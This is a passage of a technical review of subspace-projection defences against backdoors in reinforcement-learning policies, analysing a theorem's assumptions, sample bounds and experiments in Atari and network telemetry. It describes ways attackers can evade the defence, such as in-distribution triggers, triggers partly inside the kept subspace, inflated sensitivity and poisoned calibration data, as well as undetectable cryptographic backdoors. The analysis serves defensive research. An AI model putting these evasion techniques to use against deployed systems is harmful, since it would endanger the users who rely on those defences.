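The other losses come from the Lipschitz limit and the variances. L is set by the states where the policy is most sensitive, but the proof applies it at every state. The square root of the average squared distance can also be much larger than the average distance. If projection leaves 99 per cent of clean states in place and moves the rest a distance of 1, the average distance is 0.01 and the root is 0.1.

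For the approximation error, a user could avoid most of this by running the policy in the clean environment they already have, with and without the estimated projection, and comparing the rewards. If returns lie between 0 and 100, each policy needs about 740 episodes for its average return to be within 5 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. That leaves the difference between the sanitized policy's clean and attacked values. Only the part of the trigger that gets through P̂ contributes to this difference, so it shrinks as the estimate of the subspace improves. Bharti and colleagues do not use such a measurement in their theorem, and it would not remove the 1/(1−γ)² from the estimation error.

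A bound can also use information about the environment. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) treats observations that lie within a distance r of the true state. It bounds the loss by r times a constant that depends on the smoothness of the dynamics, the costs and the optimal value function. Such a bound can be much tighter if nearby states have similar futures, but it can also be much looser. In *CMR* (2026), a paper on walking robots, the bound grows with the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics raised to the power of the number of steps. If small differences between states can grow by 10 per cent per step, that factor is about 13,800 after 100 steps.

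Given a full model of the task, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts from the acceptable loss and computes how much observation error the policy tolerates. In its main problem, the adversary must choose one change to the sensor's error probabilities and keep it throughout, which makes it much weaker than an adversary who picks triggers based on the history.

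### Without discounting, or with too much of it

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, note that most benchmarks, including Atari games and simulated robots, score policies without discounting. The theorem does not cover such scores. Letting γ approach 1 does not help, because after multiplying by 1−γ to get a loss per step, the approximation error still contains 1/(1−γ) and grows without limit. Zhang and Ross prove that two standard bounds used in policy training fail in the same way.

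For tasks that continue forever, the bound uses Kemeny's constant in place of the horizon. This constant is the average number of steps the agent needs to reach a state drawn at random from its long-run distribution. If it is small, the agent soon returns to its usual pattern after a wrong action, and the bound on the average reward stays finite. But the result requires that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whichever policy it follows. This excludes the toy problem, where one step to the right is irreversible, and tasks where a robot can fall down the stairs and be unable to get up.

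For episodes of fixed length T, T replaces the effective horizon. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for language models with T(T−1) in place of the discounted version's 1/(1−γ)². The same reasoning applied to projection gives an approximation error of at most T²·L times the square root of the dropped variance, which is now averaged equally over the steps of an episode. This bound is informative only if L times that square root is below 1/T.

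A smaller γ makes every threshold easier to meet, but it can also change which action is optimal. In the toy problem, going left has a higher value than going right only if γ/(1−γ) exceeds 1, which requires γ above 0.5. At γ = 0.4, going left has a value of 0.67, so going right is optimal even though it ruins the agent's future rewards. The proof also requires the backdoor policy to be optimal in the clean environment for the same γ that appears in the bound. If the attacker trained the policy with γ = 0.99 and the user evaluates it with γ = 0.9, V* may exceed the policy's clean value, and this gap adds a loss that the theorem does not bound.

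The discount factor therefore has to reflect how long harm takes to appear. If an attack at the start stops all reward after 1,000 steps, the discounted loss is about 0.004 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 and about 368 out of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999, however, the bound is informative only if L times the square root of the dropped variance is below 0.001.

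## The assumptions behind the guarantee and what happens when they fail

Bharti and colleagues prove their bound for triggers that point only in the directions that projection drops. They also assume a gap between the variances of the kept and dropped directions, a Lipschitz policy, a limit on the average length of triggered observations, optimal behaviour in the clean environment, and independent samples from an environment with no trigger. A user can check only some of these assumptions. The assumption about direction is the only one about the trigger itself, and researchers have violated it in experiments.

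### The direction of the trigger

If part of a trigger f lies inside the safe subspace, the policy acts on Ps + Pf instead of Ps. The Lipschitz limit still protects the user when Pf is short. With L = 0.5, a Pf of length 0.1 changes the action at most 2.5 per cent of the time, but a Pf of length 4 can change it every time.

One could extend the proof to such triggers using the steps that bound the estimation error. The extra loss would then be at most L/(1−γ)² times the average length of Pf. With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.5, this factor is 5,000, so the bound reaches the largest possible value, 100, at an average length of only 0.02. The actual loss may be much smaller, but even a small departure from the assumption can make the bound uninformative.

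A user cannot check the assumption in advance because they do not know the trigger. Once they have a trigger to examine, they can compute what Uddin and colleagues call its energy fraction outside the safe subspace. This is the length of the trigger's component perpendicular to the subspace, divided by the trigger's full length. The theorem requires a fraction of 1. Since "energy" normally refers to squared length, the name can make the fraction seem more reassuring than it is. By Pythagoras, a trigger with a fraction of 0.7 still has 0.71 of its length after projection.

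Vyas and colleagues designed a trigger to break the assumption. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, so the wall's pixels vary a lot during normal play. Their trigger, which they call an in-distribution trigger, was a missing brick placed so that the screen looks ordinary but the game's mechanics practically rule it out. A projection that erased the gap would also have to discard much of the information about which bricks remain, which the agent needs to play.

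The trigger survived at every tested value of d, up to 28,000 of the 28,224 dimensions. The agent's score improved only slightly when d exceeded 25,000. This result covers one trigger in one game, and it does not contradict the theorem, whose assumptions exclude such triggers. But it shows that an attacker can choose an excluded trigger that still looks like normal play.

Bharti and colleagues also assume that the attacker adds the trigger to the observation. Their motivating example is a sticker in a car's camera view. A sticker hides whatever is behind it, so the vector it adds is the sticker's pixels minus the pixels it covers. If the background changes during normal driving, part of that vector probably lies in the safe subspace. This problem does not arise in their Boxing experiment, because the trigger overwrites a byte that is otherwise always zero.

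### Triggers in mobile-network telemetry

Uddin and colleagues measured how well projection works when the trigger lies partly inside the safe subspace. Their policy observes 160 numbers, the last 20 readings of eight network measurements such as bitrate, error rate and signal strength. It chooses between a nominal action that maintains service quality and a harmful action that degrades it. They estimated the safe subspace from 2,048 clean windows of recorded data and kept 20 directions.

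They planted backdoors with four published methods: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. In each case, the trigger made the telemetry look degraded, with lower bitrates and more errors. They report recovery, the share of the lost return that the defence restores, so 0 per cent means no improvement and 100 per cent means the return is back at its clean level.

The first test added only the part of the trigger outside the safe subspace to the observation. Recovery was 100 per cent for all four attacks. The geometry nearly guarantees this result, because after projection the policy receives the same input with or without the trigger. The test also showed that projection barely changed the return, which stayed within 0.05 of the clean level.

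In the second test, they used the whole trigger. The third column below follows from the second by Pythagoras.

| Attack | Off-subspace fraction | Length left after projection | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | about 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | about 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | about 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | about 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

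Uddin and colleagues conclude that the off-subspace fraction is the only predictor of recovery. The ordering fits the geometry, but four points are too few to support that conclusion, especially as each comes from a different attack. BadRL's trigger was a sparse patch, and without a defence it reduced the return only to about −2.2, compared with −4.6 to −4.8 for the others, so it may have been a weaker attack. The paper also gives SleeperNets' recovery as 7.5 per cent in another table. It reports no results for off-subspace fractions between 67.4 and 98.5 per cent, so we do not know how much of a trigger can lie inside the subspace before the defence fails.

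### Would a policy that never looks do as well?

The reward in these tests is the change in service quality, minus a fixed penalty c for each harmful action. An agent that takes the harmful action on all 50 steps of an episode accumulates a discounted penalty of about 39.5c, or 4.74 when c = 0.12. Uddin and colleagues report returns under attack of −0.16 with no penalty and −4.91 with c = 0.12, a difference of 4.75, so the penalty accounts for almost all the measured damage.

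A policy that ignored the telemetry and always took the nominal action would never incur it. The policy would probably match the clean return, which Uddin and colleagues describe as close to zero for a healthy run of nominal actions. It would then score 100 per cent recovery against every trigger.

The perfect scores show that projection restored the nominal action, but not that the policy could still distinguish between network conditions. Replacing every observation with the average clean window might have scored equally well.

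Two other results support this reading. Recovery stayed at 100 per cent when n fell from 2,048 to 8. If n counts windows, eight of them span at most seven directions after their average is subtracted, far fewer than the 20 the method is supposed to keep. Recovery from the confined triggers also stayed at 100 per cent with a subspace averaging about 79 degrees from the one estimated on clean data. In a task that needs different actions in different states, an error that large would probably ruin the policy.

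The experiment is therefore a poor test of the approximation error, which comes from losing useful detail. The failures are more informative because, with the whole trigger, three of the four policies mostly kept taking the harmful action after projection, even though returning to one fixed action would have been enough.

### The number of directions and the gap

The theorem needs a positive eigengap so that the safe subspace is well defined. Suppose clean states have variances of 4, 2 and 2 along three perpendicular directions and the user keeps two of them. The first direction is determined, but the second could be any direction in the plane of the other two. Two users with different recordings could choose perpendicular second directions, and a trigger that one user's projection removes would pass through the other's unchanged.

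The theorem also assumes that the user knows d. In practice, a user can choose d by listing the estimated variances from largest to smallest and cutting where they drop sharply. Bharti and colleagues found such a drop after 24 directions in Boxing and near 20,000 in Breakout. Performance under attack fell when they kept fewer directions, because the policy lost useful detail, and also when they kept more, because the extra directions let the trigger back in.

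The estimated variances can drop sharply where the true variances do not. A set of n recorded states spans at most n directions, so 1,000 Breakout screens would give at least 27,224 estimated variances of exactly zero, whatever the true values. A user who dropped every direction past that point would discard some in which the game varies but which the recording was too small to cover.

The choice of d also determines which attacks the theorem covers. A smaller d drops more directions, so the theorem covers more triggers, but the policy loses more detail. Keeping the approximation error small can conflict with keeping the eigengap large. If the user keeps every direction with measurable variance, the approximation error is almost zero, but the observations may barely vary along the last direction kept, which makes the gap tiny and the subspace hard to estimate. Cutting at a larger gap makes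 the subspace easier to estimate but may remove something the policy uses.

### Where projected clean states land

Bharti and colleagues say their method works because the backdoor policy behaves like an optimal policy in the safe subspace. Their assumptions do not guarantee this. They only require the backdoor policy to be optimal on states that an optimal policy visits in the clean environment, and projection can move one of those states to a point that the agent never visits.

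For example, suppose a car always drives in one of two lanes, at a sideways position of 0.3 or −0.3, while its forward position varies much more. If the user keeps only one direction, projection sets the sideways position to zero and puts every clean state on the line between the lanes. The car never drives there, so the attacker can choose what the policy does along the whole line.

Only the Lipschitz limit protects the user at these points. With L = 0.5, a move of 0.3 changes the action at most 7.5 per cent of the time. With L = 10, the policy could take the wrong action at every projected state, and the defence would then activate the backdoor without any trigger. The user could discover this by running the sanitized policy in the clean environment before deploying it.

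L therefore matters a great deal, and the attacker builds the network that determines it. Bharti and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because people usually train policies by gradient descent, but an attacker is not limited to ordinary training. Many policies compute a score for each action and convert the scores to probabilities. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the most likely action unchanged but can make the probabilities about 100 times as sensitive to the observation. In clean tests, the policy would just choose its most likely action more often. The approximation error would also grow by a factor of 100, and the required number of samples by a factor of 10,000.

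A user who has the weights can compute an upper bound on L by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. This bound is valid but often much too high. Without the weights, the user can only compare the policy's outputs on pairs of nearby observations. A pair with very different outputs proves that L is large, but testing more pairs can never prove that L is small everywhere, because the samples may miss the region where the attacker planted the backdoor.

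Some policies have no finite L. Uddin and colleagues use a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. The probability of an action then jumps from 0 to 1 wherever two estimates cross, so L is finite only if the policy takes the same action everywhere, in which case L is zero. Uddin and colleagues still apply Bharti and colleagues' bound to this policy.

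### Observation length and clean performance

The limit B on the average length of triggered observations is the easiest assumption to satisfy, because sensors have limited ranges. If each pixel in Breakout lies between 0 and 1, no observation can be longer than √28,224, which is 168. The user can therefore set B to 168 without knowing anything about the attacker. But the number of samples required grows with B², so using 168 instead of 10 multiplies it by about 280.

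If a trigger exceeds B, only the bound on the estimation error fails.

The assumption that the policy is optimal on clean observations is hard to check, since a user who cannot train a policy seldom knows the optimum. But the proof barely depends on it. If the policy's clean value is 10 below the optimum, the same argument bounds the loss relative to that clean value, and the user adds 10 to bound the loss relative to the optimum.

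Good performance on clean states is also no evidence that a policy lacks a backdoor. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) prove that an attacker can poison training so that a policy optimal for the poisoned task is also optimal on clean states.

Testing may also miss rare clean states. If a state appears in one episode in 10,000, a user who runs 1,000 test episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. The theorem assumes that the policy acts optimally in that state too, and if it doesn't, the test would probably not reveal it.

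### The trusted environment

The user needs a trigger-free recording. Suppose instead that a trigger of length 5 appears at random in 10 per cent of the recorded states. The trigger adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25 to the variance along its direction. If this pushes that direction into the top d directions, the user keeps it as part of the safe subspace and the projection lets the trigger through.

Uddin and colleagues tested this by estimating the subspace from data with 10 per cent contamination. For BadRL's whole trigger, recovery fell from 99.9 per cent to zero. TrojDRL stayed at zero, SleeperNets fell from 7.5 to 6.7 per cent, and Q-Incept rose from zero to 33 per cent, a rise they do not explain. The BadRL result is the worrying one because contamination disabled a defence that had worked almost perfectly. The recorded states are unlabelled, so a user may be unable to tell that this has happened.

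The clean environment must also resemble the one where the policy will operate. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its detector, which also learns from clean recordings. If a user calibrates a car in dry weather, the recordings may not show how rain changes the camera image. Projection could then remove much of the visible effect of rain, including detail the policy needs, and the car might drive badly in rain even with no attacker. The theorem does not cover this loss, because it assumes the recorded states come from the same environment as deployment.

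The theorem also requires independent samples, and Bharti and colleagues' success with correlated ones may not hold when the states come from only a few games. *BehaviorGuard* includes a retest of projection on three Atari games with much worse results than theirs:

| Game | Clean, no defence | Clean, projection | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
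| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

Projection helped considerably against the triggers but reduced the clean return by about half. In Bharti and colleagues' experiments, the sanitized policy regained its original clean performance once they had enough samples. Poor calibration may explain the difference. In *BehaviorGuard*'s timing comparison, projection was calibrated on only ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps, which gives at most 20,000 closely related screens, fewer than the 28,224 dimensions of a Breakout observation. If the main comparison used the same recordings, the subspace would have left out much of the game.

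### Defences that cover more triggers

Uddin and colleagues' autoencoder, a neural network trained only on clean windows, is the closest alternative to projection. It compresses each window to 24 numbers and rebuilds it, and the policy acts on the rebuilt window. A linear projection can only keep or drop whole directions, but an autoencoder can also learn which combinations of readings normally occur together, so it can remove a trigger that makes each reading plausible but the combination strange. Theirs recovered 94.7 to 100 per cent of the return lost to the whole triggers, though a policy that always took the nominal action would probably have done equally well.

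Part of Bharti and colleagues' proof still applies to an autoencoder, because the bound on the clean loss uses only the distance between an observation and its replacement. The autoencoder's mean squared error was 0.124. If this is an average over the 160 readings, the typical distance is about 4.5. With L = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is then about 22,000, far above 100, the largest possible value for rewards between 0 and 1.

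The step that removes the trigger depends on the projection being linear, so it does not carry over to this autoencoder. No one has identified a class of triggers for which the autoencoder provably gives the policy the same input with the trigger as without it. An attacker might find a triggered window that the autoencoder reconstructs with the trigger intact.

Vyas and colleagues instead look inside the network for signs of a trigger. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and noted the usual range of each. During an episode, their detector counts how many neurons leave their usual range and raises an alarm if there are too many. The best version detected 92 per cent of episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3 per cent of clean ones.

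The detector was tested in a small grid world where the agent has to avoid lava, so it is not known whether it would have caught the missing brick in Breakout. It was also chosen as the best of nine detectors, each with 80 possible alarm thresholds, by comparing results on triggered episodes. A user has no such episodes and might choose a worse detector or threshold.

Even a 3 per cent false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, the detector raises about 30 false alarms for each real trigger. Handing control to a human at every alarm might be acceptable for a delivery robot, but probably not for a car on a motorway.

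*BehaviorGuard* compares the policy's action probabilities with their averages on clean runs. If they look unusual for five steps in a row, the defence starts replacing the policy's action, with probability one half at each step, with the most common clean action at that point in an episode. It raised the return under attack in Breakout from 33 to 518, and it also worked against triggers spread over several steps and against opponents whose moves trigger a backdoor.

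However, five steps is too long for some attacks. In Bharti and colleagues' toy problem, one false observation sends the agent right, and it can never return, so *BehaviorGuard* would not intervene in time. The *BehaviorGuard* paper also leaves for future work any test against attackers who deliberately keep the action probabilities close to normal.

Guo and Huang's detector, PolicyGuard, fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to clean sequences of states and actions. It then scores each new step as it happens, using the model's variance, which is high when the step is unlike anything in the clean data. On average, a random triggered step scored higher than a random clean one about 86 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent, both for triggers added to the observation and for triggers made of an opponent's moves. The detector works without access to the policy's weights,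 but it only raises an alarm, so the user still needs a safe way to respond.

PolicyGuard includes a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected score than clean ones. The theorem assumes that the network's internal representation of a triggered step is farther from the reference points for clean behaviour than that of a clean step. It therefore assumes most of what a user would want it to prove, and a careful attacker would try to make that assumption false.

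The proof also relies on the inference that a point farther from every reference point must have a higher variance, which is not always true. For example, suppose two reference points are 0.46 apart, the kernel has width 1 and there is no uncertainty about the model's values at those points. A clean point 0.46 from each has a variance of about 0.148, while a triggered point 0.57 from one and 1.01 from the other has a lower variance, about 0.136. Even if the theorem held, it would compare average scores and would not limit how much reward an attacker can destroy.

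These defences work on triggers that defeat projection, and for many users that is more useful than a theorem whose assumptions they cannot check. But the evidence for these defences comes from the attacks that researchers tried. Guo and Huang tested attackers who knew about their detector, and in two games those attackers could not combine a working backdoor, good clean performance and a low score, though a different attacker might succeed.

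### Limits on finding a planted backdoor

A user might hope to inspect the policy before deployment and reject it if it contains a backdoor. For supervised models, such as image classifiers, this is sometimes impossible in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that an attacker can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any such model. A digital signature is a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor activates only when the input carries a valid signature, so a user testing inputs without the key has practically no chance of triggering it.

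The paper also gives a stronger result for certain models built on random features. The attacker can use the prescribed training algorithm and data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. The backdoor stays hidden even from a user who has the weights and the training data. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The proofs concern a user who looks for the backdoor without having the attacker's trigger, so they do not rule out runtime detectors. Once the attacker shows the trigger, the policy behaves differently, and a detector may notice the unusual input or action, but only after the attack has begun.

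*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common way of planting backdoors cannot hide them this well. If the attacker influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn from those examples the rule for which inputs count as triggers. A user with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the user to learn.

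Kaneko's result gives little assurance to someone who downloads a policy. In Bharti and colleagues' setting, the attacker controls the whole training process and can edit the weights directly, which Kaneko's result excludes. The user also has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that getting representative examples is a separate problem, and that reconstructing the rule is different from detecting or removing a backdoor.

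Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues developed their 2024 method for removing backdoors without finding them. It requires the correct answers to be random self-reducible, which means that one can compute the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function h of the input in modular arithmetic. To find h(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for h(x + r) and h(r), and subtracts. Each query is uniformly random on its own, so a trigger in x never reaches the model in recognisable form. If the model is right on 99 per cent of random inputs, the difference is right at least 98 per cent of the time, whatever the attacker put in x.

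Unlike projection, this method works for triggers in any direction and needs no Lipschitz limit. But it requires the task to have the right structure, which most control tasks do not seem to have. For example, adding a random screen to a game screen does not produce another position in the game, and the best actions in random positions generally do not determine the best action in the current one.

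## How many clean samples are needed as the state dimension grows

Bharti and colleagues state in their abstract that the number of clean samples needed is of order D/[(1−γ)⁴ε²], where D is the state dimension, so doubling D should double the number of samples. Their theorem contains a further factor of d and can require far more. Yet the defence worked in their Atari experiments with a tiny fraction of the number the formula gives, apparently because clean states did not vary at all in the directions that the projection removed.

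### The full formula

The theorem guarantees an estimation error of at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ, if

n ≥ C · d · B² · L² · K⁴ · ‖Σ‖² · (D + log(2/δ)) / [g² · (1−γ)⁴ · ε²].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of clean samples, each from its own clean episode |
| C | A fixed constant whose value the paper does not give |
| D, d | Dimension of the state, and number of directions kept |
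| B | Limit on the average length of the observations under attack |
| L | Lipschitz constant of the policy |
| K | How heavy the tails of the clean states are |
| ‖Σ‖ | Largest variance of the clean states in any direction |
| g | Eigengap between the last direction kept and the first one dropped |

In this formula, raising accuracy increases the number of samples needed much more than raising confidence does. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only about 11 to D, while halving ε quadruples n.

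The abstract treats d as a constant, but d often grows with D. If d grows in proportion to D, the number of samples the theorem requires is quadratic in D, rather than linear as the abstract suggests. For example, doubling the height and width of a game screen quadruples D. If d also quadruples, the theorem requires 16 times as many samples.

When each pixel has a fixed range, the Euclidean norm of an observation can grow as the square root of D, so B² can contribute another factor of D. The number of clean samples required would then grow as D³, unless the policy becomes less sensitive to each pixel as the number of pixels rises.

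### From recorded states to a covariance matrix

To keep the bound on the estimation error at or below ε, the user needs

‖P − P̂‖ ≤ (1−γ)²ε/(B·L).

The first step of the proof is to determine how close the covariance matrix of n recorded states, Σₙ, is to the true matrix Σ. This is easy in a single direction, where 200 samples of Gaussian data give the variance to within about 10 per cent. But the estimate has to be accurate in every direction at once, including whichever one has the largest error.

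Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, describe the standard way to handle this. One picks a finite set of directions dense enough that good estimates along all of them imply good estimates everywhere. In D dimensions, 9^D directions are enough. The chance that at least one estimate is bad is at most 9^D times the chance for a single direction, and that chance falls exponentially as n grows. So n only has to keep up with the logarithm of 9^D, which is about 2.2D. The result, when n is large compared with D, is

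‖Σₙ − Σ‖ ≤ C · K² · ‖Σ‖ · √[(D + log(2/δ))/n].

K appears because heavy tails make variances hard to estimate. K is about 1.6 for a normal distribution and is never below about 1.2. Rare features make it large. For example, if a byte of memory is nonzero in only one of every 1,000 clean states, K is at least about 12, so K⁴ is at least about 21,000.

### From the covariance matrix to the subspace

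A small error in the covariance matrix can rotate the subspace a lot if the eigengap is small. The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a two-dimensional example. Suppose the variances along the two axes are 1.01 and 0.99, so the leading direction is the first axis. An error of size 0.014 can make both variances 1 and the covariance 0.01, which rotates the leading direction by 45 degrees, onto the diagonal.

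The Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, limits this rotation. Bharti and colleagues use a version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, which needs a gap only between the true variances. The usual statement compares true variances with estimated ones. Two d-dimensional subspaces have d angles between them, θ₁ to θ_d, and the theorem gives

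√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_d) ≤ 2√d · ‖Σₙ − Σ‖ / g.

The diagonal cloud with variances 3.9 and 0.1 has g = 3.8 and d = 1. If the covariance matrix is off by 0.1, the sine of the angle is at most 0.053, so the angle is at most about 3 degrees. With variances of 2.1 and 1.9, the same error gives a limit of 1 on the sine, which doesn't restrict the angle at all.

Bharti and colleagues bound ‖P − P̂‖ by √2 times the left side. Putting the two steps together gives

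‖P − P̂‖ ≤ 2√(2d) · C · K² · (‖Σ‖/g) · √[(D + log(2/δ))/n].

They then require the right side to be at most (1−γ)²ε/(B·L) and solve for n. Because n is under a square root, solving for it squares the other factors, so √d becomes d, K² becomes K⁴ and (1−γ)² becomes (1−γ)⁴.

### The factor d can go

The left side of the Davis–Kahan inequality adds up all d angles, but the proof only needs the largest one, because it asks how far projection could misplace a single observation. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* shows that ‖P − P̂‖ is exactly the sine of the largest angle, so the √2 is unnecessary too. And Cai, Ma and Wu (2013), in *Optimal Estimation and Rank Detection for Sparse Spiked Covariance Matrices*, prove directly that

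‖P − P̂‖ ≤ 2‖Σₙ − Σ‖/g,

with no √d.

Substituting this inequality divides the sample requirement by 2d, which is 48 for Boxing and about 40,000 for Breakout. The abstract's claim that the requirement is of order D is therefore correct if the other quantities stay fixed, although the paper's proof does not establish it.

### When the effective rank can replace D

The argument with 9^D directions treats all directions alike. If clean states barely vary in most of them, there is much less to get wrong. Koltchinskii and Lounici show that for bell-shaped data the average error in the covariance matrix depends on the effective rank,

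r = (sum of all the variances) / (largest variance),

and they prove a matching lower bound. Their upper bound on the average also holds for other data with light tails. *Concentration Inequalities for Sample Cross-Covariances* (2026) describes it as a now-standard message that the effective rank is often what matters, and cites a version that holds with high probability. In the formula, r can then take the place of D, up to a constant.

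The effective rank r never exceeds D, and *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) notes that it can be much smaller when the variances decrease quickly. If the variance in direction j is 1/j², then r stays below 1.65 however large D is. If instead every dropped direction has variance 1 and every kept direction has variance 5, r is at least D/5 and the user gains little.

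But a small effective rank tends to come with a small eigengap. With variances of 1/j² and d = 10, the gap is 1/100 − 1/121, or about 0.0017. The factor ‖Σ‖²/g² is then about 330,000, which outweighs any saving from replacing D. In general, each of the d kept variances is at least g, so r is at least d·g/‖Σ‖, and r·‖Σ‖²/g² is therefore at least d. Even with both improvements, the formula's value still grows at least in proportion to the number of directions kept.

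Much of that 330,000 comes from the method of proof. Wahl (2020), in *Lower bounds for invariant statistical models with applications to principal component analysis*, shows that for these variances the sum of squared sines is of order d²·log(d)/n, or about 230/n at d = 10, whereas the two-step argument gives over 1,000,000/n. *Functional Principal Component Analysis* (2026) identifies the same problem for data that consist of whole curves, where applying a global covariance bound and then a crude eigengap inequality gives a much larger error than a refined analysis. The Davis–Kahan theorem cannot be improved for arbitrary errors, but Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, prove a better bound for errors unrelated to the structure of the matrix, as random noise often is.

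### How far the rate can improve

Suppose clean states are bell-shaped, with variance a in each kept direction and a smaller variance b in each dropped one. Cai and colleagues' results imply that, in the worst case over such distributions, no method can bring the average of ‖P − P̂‖² below the order of

(D − d) · a·b / [n · (a − b)²].

They also show that an estimate from the sample covariance matrix reaches this rate when D − d is a sizeable share of D.

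When b is comparable to a, this is close to what the formula gives without its factor d, so the linear growth with D is real. Wahl's lower bound, which covers arbitrary variances, has a factor of d(D − d) in this case because it measures all the angles together. The factor d in Bharti and colleagues' theorem would belong in a statement about total error, such as Wahl's.

The lower bound contains a·b where the two-step argument has a², so as b approaches zero, the lower bound also approaches zero while the two-step requirement hardly changes.

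These results concern how accurately anyone can locate the subspace. They do not prove that a user needs that many samples to be safe, because a policy may tolerate a badly estimated subspace. They also leave open whether the factor (1−γ)⁴ is necessary. The same factor appears in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022), which studies the different problem of learning a policy that withstands changes in the environment's dynamics. With S states and A actions, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of S²A/[(1−γ)⁴ε²] samples, compared with SA/[(1−γ)³ε²] for ordinary learning. Panaganti and Kalathil trace the extra factors to a covering argument in their proof and do not know whether the problem requires them.

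### What happened in Boxing and Breakout

Bharti and colleagues trained a backdoor policy for each of two games, Boxing and Breakout, and then sanitized it. In Boxing, the agent sees 32 bytes, eight from each of the last four time steps. When the trigger appears in the unused byte, the agent walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back. In Breakout, the trigger is a 6 by 6 pixel square in the top left of the arena. When it appears, the agent stops moving and quickly loses its lives.

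The number of clean samples, n, ranged from 1 to 24 in Boxing and from 2,048 to 36,864 in Breakout. Each plotted score is an average over four trials of five episodes. In both games, the score under attack rose with n until it matched the clean score of the unprotected policy. Vyas and colleagues repeated the Breakout experiment with 32,768 samples and about 20,000 directions, and the defence again neutralised this kind of trigger.

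The theorem's formula can be evaluated for comparison, but only with invented constants, none of which comes from the experiments. The table uses C = B = L = K = ‖Σ‖ = g = 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| | Boxing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| State dimension D | 32 | 28,224 |
| Directions kept, d | 24 | about 20,000 |
| Samples the formula requires | 9 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| The same without the factor d | 4 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
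| Largest n on the curves | 24 | 36,864 |

Each sample needs its own episode. If an episode lasted a minute, collecting the required samples would take about 1,700 years of play for Boxing and more than a billion years for Breakout.

Most of the invented constants make the sample requirement too low. K cannot be as low as 1. B should also be larger, because with 24 kept directions of variance 1, a clean Boxing state has a typical length of about 4.9, which would multiply the requirement by 24. A longer horizon would raise it further. A γ of 0.9 would lower it by a factor of 10,000 if ε stayed at 10, but the largest possible value would then also be 10, so the guarantee would be empty.

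The example sets both ‖Σ‖ and g to 1. The eigengap g can equal the largest variance ‖Σ‖ only if every kept direction has that variance and every dropped direction has none. The clean states in the example therefore lie exactly in the safe subspace, and for such states a few dozen samples can be enough.

### Why so few samples were enough

If clean states have exactly zero variance in the dropped directions, every recorded state lies in the safe subspace, and so does the span of those states. Projecting onto that span therefore removes the trigger completely, even with a single sample. Further samples only restore clean detail that the policy needs.

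Each sample can add at most one new direction, so spanning the safe subspace takes at least d samples. If clean states are spread continuously over the subspace, d independent samples are also enough. The estimated projection then equals the true one, so the policy receives exactly the clean state and its value under attack is V*. The argument does not involve γ, ε, L, B or the size of the eigengap.

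The experiments fit this account. The Boxing curve ends at 24 samples, which is also the number of directions kept, and the Breakout curve runs from well below 20,000 to well above it. The account would also explain why the user needs about twice as many states when they are correlated, since neighbouring states often repeat directions already seen. Uddin and colleagues' perfect recovery from eight calibration windows is much weaker evidence, because their task hardly required the policy to use its observations.

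The choice of d matters because too large a value keeps directions in which the recorded states do not vary. Bharti and colleagues never kept such a direction with their cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰. But if a user with ten recorded Boxing states kept 24 directions, the algorithm would choose the other 14 arbitrarily from these unused directions, and the trigger's direction might lie partly among them.

The same thing happens when d is too high, which explains why keeping extra directions let the trigger through even with 40 samples in Boxing and 32,768 in Breakout. In Boxing, keeping one extra direction, picked at random from the eight that should be removed, would let through an eighth of the trigger's squared length on average. For a trigger of length 255, the part that gets through would typically have a length of about 90.

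Atari memory and screens take discrete values, so d samples may fall short of spanning everything. A direction that clean play uses once in 1,000 states will usually be missing from a recording of 24. A simple argument limits the damage. Among n+1 independent clean states, at most d can lie outside the span of all the others. By symmetry, a new clean state lies outside the span of the n recorded ones with probability at most d/(n+1). Projection leaves every other state untouched, so the performance difference lemma bounds the average loss by

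d / [(n+1)·(1−γ)²].

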